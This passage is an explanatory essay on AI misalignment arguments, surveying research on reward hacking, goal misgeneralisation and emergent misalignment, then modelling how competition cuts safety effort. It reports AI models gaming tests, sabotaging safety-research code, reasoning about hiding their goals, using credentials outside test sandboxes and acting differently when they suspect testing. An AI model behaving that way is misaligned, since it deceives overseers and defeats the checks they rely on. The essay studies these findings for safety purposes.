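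Small experiments can measure how intelligence correlates with good behaviour, which lists of famous names can't. In 2019 the economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos reported on groups that played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test began by cooperating at similar rates, but the higher-scoring groups went on to cooperate much more. The cleverer players don't seem to have started out nicer, and may just have learned faster that cooperation benefited them. This is what we would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. It also suggests that clever agents with bad goals may behave well for as long as they gain by it.

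The third premise holds as a claim about possibility, because a single brilliant murderer shows that human-level intelligence doesn't ensure goodness. Human behavior is much weaker evidence of how often a machine would turn out badly. Bostrom points out that human minds form a small cluster among the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure. Nearly everyone also grew up depending on other people's care. Most people are decent enough to live beside, and much of that decency probably comes from this shared background, so a machine without it could have goals stranger than any criminal's.

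On the other hand, developers can try to shape a system's goals in a way parents can't, by training, testing and discarding many versions before they release one. Machines also learn from human culture, through far more text than any person could read. But no human has ever had the culture without the biology, so comparing machines with humans can't show whether culture alone would be enough to produce human values. Psychopaths may come closest to such a case. They grow up among ordinary moral rules and can often state them correctly but care little about following them, though most never kill anyone.

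## What goals trained models acquire

Language models learn from human culture but don't share human biology, so their behavior is the best available evidence on whether culture alone can produce human values. Researchers have to infer a model's goals from its behavior.

Developers influence a model's goals by choosing how to score its behaviour and which situations to train it in. Reward misspecification occurs when the score measures something other than what the developers want. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the score is right, but the model learns a different goal that happened to earn a similar score in training. Both can occur in a single system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

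### Rewarding the wrong thing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recalls an agent whose designers rewarded it for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked dry. The agent put a bucket over its head, saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering.

Language models can go wrong in the same way during reinforcement learning. Here, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose honest work passes a coding task's automatic tests 60% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests works 95% of the time. Attempts that use the trick score higher on average, so training makes the trick more common, even though nobody wants it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

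Models also exploit loopholes in their training tasks when companies train real products. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that were meant to fix faulty software but instead searched for fixes that other people had already published. One installed a released version of a program and looked for the fix in its source code. The developers removed leaked solutions from the training tasks and added examples of better conduct to an earlier stage of training. They also used a "hack agent" to search the tasks for loopholes until it could find no more. This shows that a company can notice the problem and reduce it during development, but a more capable model might find loopholes that the hack agent missed.

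*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested agents in small simulated worlds, concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of training capable models on proxies (measurable stand-ins for what people want), which makes an easy fix less likely. Human ratings are proxies too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), modern training compresses complicated human values into simple reward signals. For example, if raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model can become sycophantic.

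### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to play a maze game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up one key, but not for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so a good player picked up every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it could use only half the keys.

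The reward was correct throughout. But when keys are scarce, an agent that values keys for their own sake acts almost exactly like one that values only chests, so both score well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that the two goals are barely distinguishable in most mazes with three keys and ten chests, but can be told apart in most mazes with ten keys and three chests.

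More varied training can help. In another of Langosco's games, the agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. However, developers can deliberately vary only the features they think of, and a language model's training has far more features that could matter than this game does.

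A system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that is merely incompetent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm to its score. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner, was penalised repeatedly, and scored worse than it would have by acting at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that making a system better at predicting the world can worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

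Shah and colleagues also found a harmless case in a language model. They gave DeepMind's Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask the user for the values before answering. When they asked it to add 6 and 2, it first asked what 6 was.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, released in early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws and no warning. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader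 set of 48. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as highly surprising.

When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was nearly the same. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that misalignment depended on the content of the training examples, and that it could not be explained only by models becoming less competent and making mistakes that look malicious. Changes in ability correlated only weakly (−0.04 to −0.27) with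 changes in four kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, offers a better explanation based on the network's internal activity. The researchers reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a tool that separates the network's activity into patterns people can interpret. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

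This suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, including villains. Villains are likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes them more prominent, and the model shows more of their other behaviour too. Nadaf found a similar structure in a smaller model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit. But in this model, the security-course examples produced at least as much misalignment as the ordinary ones, so the effect of intention may not hold for every model.

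Training on good examples can easily remove the visible signs of this kind of misalignment, but the problem can remain hidden. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as Python code. In some tests, coding cues still brought out misalignment after 10,000 examples of good conduct.

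In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A developer who tested only the road trip prompt would have concluded that the model was safe.

### From cheating to sabotage

Developers sometimes reward cheating by mistake, whereas they have no reason to train a model on insecure code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effects of rewarding cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on a selection of Anthropic's real training tasks that allowed those cheats.

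As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals, though nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding them. When they asked it to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

One effective remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways. The technique may work for the same reason as the security-course version of the code, which is that cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character.

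Other researchers have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in 2026. They found low rates of misalignment on most of their tests and no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

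The effect was clearer in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time and became broadly misaligned, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a combined scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over several training runs, compared with 0.25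 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's stated views can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from further training.

These experiments show how a common engineering mistake could give a model hostile aims that nobody intended, even if the model has no superhuman ability. They cannot show how often this happens in ordinary development, because the researchers chose tasks that allowed cheating and hinted at how to do it.

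### Consistent errors and random errors

A model that sabotages safety research in 12% of attempts is dangerous, but it does not seem to be following a steady plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models tend to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong result or by acting inconsistently. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided the errors into two parts:

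error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The study defines "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0, the model always makes the same mistake, and at 1, its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Across all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents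 more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is evidence against the picture of AI as a single-minded schemer, but error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a larger model has 0.03 and 0.05. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.08, but the incoherent share rises from 25% to about 63%.

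The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believed that none had a seriously misspecified reward. Where the training goal is wrong, they worry that more capable models will pursue it more consistently, and that this will cause most of the remaining error. Randomness is also easier to correct than bias. When they averaged several answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent can't average actions it has already taken in the world, but it can often check its work before acting.

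If AI failures are mostly random, accidents remain a serious concern, but many copies of a system seem less likely to work together to seize power.

### Does good conduct rise with ability?

If more capable models also behaved better, the danger would shrink as AI advanced. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 26 chat models. They combined the models' scores on twelve ordinary tests into one measure of general ability, then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

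| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resists human-written attempts to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
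| Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

More capable models scored higher on tests of moral knowledge, but they were more sycophantic and tended to behave worse in the adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores for moral knowledge may rise with general ability while scores for conduct may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it. They called their paper *Safetywashing* because a company could present a gain in general ability as progress on safety. The correlations do not show that ability causes bad conduct, because the models came from different developers who trained them differently. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026.

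Newer research also shows no single trend. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) found that truthfulness scores fell as reasoning scores rose across eight small models from one family, with a correlation of −0.989. Among larger models from other families, the two scores rose together, with correlations above 0.78. But the paper measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which Ren and colleagues had found to track general ability, so the improvement may be mostly in knowledge.

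*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared the conduct of larger and smaller models from the same families under pressure to meet a performance target. In some cases, the larger model found a way to game the target that the smaller one had not used. In others, the larger model foresaw the harm, refused the shortcut and reported that it had missed the target. The study concludes that scale has no "fixed safety direction", and that ability amplifies whichever consideration has more influence on the model's plan.

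Good conduct of one kind can also come at the expense of another. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how faithfully models handled content that conflicted with their trained views. The shortfall in faithfulness was 7.2 percentage points in the smaller of two Llama models, 26.1 in the larger, and 32.3 in a Claude Sonnet model. A user who asks for a fair summary of an offensive argument may get a distorted one without being told. This is far from a catastrophe, but it is a case of a model's values overriding its instructions, and more safety training made the problem worse.

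Developers can nonetheless make models both more capable and better behaved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's models used credentials or files from outside an isolated test environment that the company had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave differently in real use.

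Models of similar ability behave very differently, which suggests that their behavior depends heavily on how developers train them. A developer therefore can't count on the next model to behave better just because it is smarter.

### The case that language models are human-like by default

Most of these experiments were designed to find or produce bad behaviour. In ordinary conversation, language models seem to have broadly human-like aims, as AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) observes. The orthogonality thesis allows a capable system to have almost any goal, but the essay argues that we should expect language models to acquire roughly human goals because they learn to reason largely by imitating people. It adds that models have become excellent at reasoning without becoming single-minded maximisers of anything.

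Thorstad argues that language models interpret instructions in context, whereas reward misspecification is easy to imagine if developers have to write a goal in code, such as "cure cancer as quickly as possible", and a machine then pursues it literally. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

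Thorstad also thinks misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations. A small network trained only on mazes may come to value keys, but a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Some misalignment will remain, but a small amount can be harmless, as it would be in an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad argues that no known example comes close to the indifference to human welfare that a catastrophe would require.

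Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that because human values differ from person to person, an AI's values can be acceptable if they come close enough, without matching one exact set. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of an AI's values could ruin the future. Grace replies that a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems that generate faces almost never do. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the remaining errors may be small.

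This is a strong case, and it explains why language models have been much easier to live with than many people feared. But the AI Frontiers essay itself points out that newer reasoning models go through a second phase of training, which rewards correct answers in fields such as mathematics. This phase resembles the training of game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which find strategies that no human would use. Such training could make human-like aims drift, and MacDiarmid's experiment shows one way this could happen. Developers, including MiMo's, have been scaling up this second phase.

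Human text also describes many people who would be dangerous in power. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment to web pages with stories about villains and domination. However, fine-tuning models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Training on stories about villains therefore does not seem to be enough to make a model misaligned, which gives some support to the optimists.

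### Telling understanding from adoption

The main reply to Thorstad is Krakovna's point that a system could understand human values without adopting them. Dung applies it to language models. Nobody doubted that a sufficiently intelligent system could understand human values, and the difficulty was always making those values its goals. A model that cares about people and a model that merely knows what a caring person would say would both give GPT-4o's answer about tumours, so the answer doesn't show which kind of model GPT-4o is.

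Grace acknowledges a similar gap in the comparison with faces. Developers can see when a face generator leaves out a nose, but a system that understood its situation might pretend to have the values they wanted, and its real values could be very different.

Researchers would learn more from observing what a model does when it could gain by behaving badly than from asking it moral questions. A model that had adopted human values would usually refuse to cheat even if it had good reason to think nobody would find out, while a model that only understood those values might cheat whenever it would benefit. Current models often suspect they are being tested, so researchers need records of real work as well as staged opportunities to cheat.

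A second sign of caring about people would be that it doesn't depend on irrelevant details, such as whether they are on a road trip or a fishing trip, or whether the answer has to be Python code. Researchers could also check what happens to a model's values when later training rewards something harmful. Values that disappear after 6,000 examples of bad code are shallow in at least one sense, though people's values can also change under pressure. Tools for reading a network's internal activity might eventually give more direct evidence by showing whether its representation of somebody's interests affects its decisions or only how it describes those interests.

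The recreated incident from the UK AI Security Institute's testing offers a little evidence of this kind. Claude Mythos 5 could recognise, when asked, that its actions would harm real people, but it did not check carefully before deciding that those people were simulated. Humans also talk themselves into convenient beliefs, so a model could have failed in this way because it had learned to be like them.

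## How competition reduces safety effort

Developers can often correct a model's bad habits if they look for them, as MiMo's developers and Anthropic did. But this work takes skilled staff, computing power and time, which a company could instead use to get ahead of its competitors. The fourth premise is that competition makes developers put less into safety than they would without rivals. This doesn't follow from the second premise, because companies could all keep building AI carefully.

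### A model of a careless race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

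A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds, and 0 if anybody's project ends in disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from overtaking is just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's project succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

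*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would cut its own precautions and win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can win with a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose a level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer a 30% chance of success to certain defeat. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its level to 0.4 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

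### More teams, more enmity and more information

The size of the lead varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues average over many possible races. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
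|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely in every row of the table, and so does adding teams. The case in which teams have no information shows why adding teams raises the risk. A small cut in precautions improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five.

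Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners. When enmity is low, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

The results also depend on how much a team can gain by taking risks. When µ is large, capability matters much more than risk-taking, and the race is safer. Adding teams can then reduce the danger further. If µ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

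The model gives the direction of each effect and a reason for it. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's capability or enmity on these scales.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a parameter, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when a lead is more decisive, because a country can then greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety.

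Emery-Xu and colleagues also revise the finding about information. Countries compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer than keeping them private. Countries that don't know their rivals' capabilities may race against a threat that doesn't exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Einstein, who had urged the United States to study nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

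Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so the same total resources produce faster and more dangerous development. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning applies in Tan's "suicide region".

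One of their results implies that proposed limits on computing power could increase the danger in an industry with few companies. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms it also makes AGI safer, because each firm can then put more into both speed and safety.

Rivalry can also reduce the time available for safety research, even if spending on it stays the same. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each give 5% of their computing power to safety. In the main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe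 is 4.1%. If they keep racing but each raise their safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. It also ends with AI well beyond human level, so an argument without superintelligence can't use its numbers. Such an argument can still use the mechanism, which is that safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a slower industry has more of it when each new level of capability arrives.

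### When rivals can respond to each other

Companies in a real race can change course when they see what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can advance or pause at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low, hold back without any agreement or government order if it is high, and may do either at levels in between.

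Firms that start level with safety knowledge gain from joint restraint only if the yearly risk of disaster is at least as large as the extra yearly profit growth from racing. If racing made profits grow ten percentage points faster, two firms that cared only about profit would accept an almost 10% risk of disaster each year, which is very high by ordinary standards. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to others.

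Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that develops a system in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In a continuing race, a firm that can see its rival holding back can more safely hold back too, whereas in a single race, seeing a close rival gives a team a reason to cut corners. AI companies release new models every few months, so the continuing race seems the better description, at least until one company believes that its next model will decide the race.

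### Three assumptions

The worked example from *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that safety precautions slow development, that the winner takes all, and that everyone shares the harm. Relaxing each assumption in turn shows how much the result depends on it.

In the model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by a full unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the second team would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Some safety work doesn't slow a team down because it also improves the product, such as stopping a coding agent from cheating on its tests. But customers get little benefit from the weeks that outside testers spend on a finished model.

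Enmity measures how much of the prize the loser misses. In AI, the runner-up can still earn billions of dollars and release a better model a few months later. This should weaken the pressure to cut corners on any one release, particularly if no release will lead to superintelligence. But every company's precautions then matter, not only the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because safety is then a public good that each side is tempted to leave to the other. Small risks also add up. If 50 releases each carried an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

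Sharing the harm makes teams less careful. If a disaster hurt only the team that caused it, the second team could stay behind and be sure of a payoff of 1 − *e*. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader could then keep its lead at a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be 30% instead of 60%. When everyone shares the harm, a team can't protect itself by staying out of the race, so it has less to lose by joining in. Ordinary failures of AI products, such as faulty code, mostly harm the maker and its customers. An existential catastrophe would harm everyone, so the assumption of shared harm fits best in the case that matters most to the argument.

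### How people behave in a race

People may not calculate as the players in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe, advance a step and a half and get a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

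Players facing a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 90%, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In analyses they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often, but this result was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

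These results fit the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but another experiment would have to confirm them, because researchers who try many analyses will find some patterns by chance. Each player's risk also affected only that player, so the experiment can't show what people do when one player's carelessness endangers both.

### What AI companies have done

Few company cases provide clear evidence on both whether safety effort fell and whether competition was the reason.

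In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, down from months in the past. People familiar with the testing linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI's new safety framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

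This is evidence on both questions, though it comes from unnamed people. The number of days spent testing is an imperfect measure of effort. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and how much a developer can conclude from tests that find no problems depends on how many it ran rather than how long they took. But some problems take people time to find. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing.

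The same month, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In announcing the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

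The clause is direct evidence that a rival's conduct can affect a developer's standards, but it doesn't show that safety effort fell, because the company could keep such a clause for years without using it. The condition about overall risk makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already plan attacks with a rival's unguarded model, a second one helps them little. But each misaligned system is a new source of danger. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would cause one is almost 10%.

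Anthropic weakened a safety commitment because of competition. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment and relied more on published plans and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

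Kaplan's explanation leaves little doubt that rivalry mattered, but a weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean less safety work, and Anthropic later voluntarily delayed training a model. The original promise may still have been valuable in itself. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to slow down too. A firm can't have that effect if it may change its mind whenever it falls behind.

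Other evidence is disputed or too general to answer either question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Grey and Segerie reproduce the Future of Life Institute's grades from the summer of 2025, when none of the leading developers it graded scored above a D for planning against existential risks. The institute campaigns for a pause and may be a strict grader. Even if the grades are fair, they show only that effort was low at one time, and a company without competitors might also have earned a D.

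Resignations raise a similar problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned on 8 September, citing major concerns about the industry's attitude to safety and its record. Many other AI researchers publicly agreed with him. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, and people rarely leave such jobs lightly. But a poor record doesn't show that the industry has become worse, and it can result from overconfidence or inexperience as well as competition.

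### Pressure from governments

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in October 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

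This case shows that a company can suffer heavily for refusing a powerful customer, although Anthropic kept its limits, so it is not an example of falling safety effort. The pressure came from the government, but competition made it more effective because the Pentagon could buy from another company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breach in February 2026. Some other customers seem to have approved of Anthropic's position, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States that weekend.

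Governments can also weaken safety effort across an industry when they see themselves as racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could start a race to the bottom in regulation and in companies' own practices. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. A rule that applied to every American company would remove much of the competitive pressure between them, but a government that fears falling behind China has a reason not to impose it. Rendall and colleagues argue that this fear is partly misplaced, because China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

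### Companies that accept the cost

Several developers have recently spent more on safety while competition remained intense. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused training and extended its monitoring to most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is a serious burden for a company short of chips.

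OpenAI also followed its own rules when they became inconvenient. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model was the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which required stronger safeguards. A developer that cared only about speed would have had a strong motive to find that the model fell just short of the threshold.

However, much of this effort followed an embarrassing failure. The argument for existential risk concerns an accident that nobody could learn from, so the precautions have to be taken before it happens.

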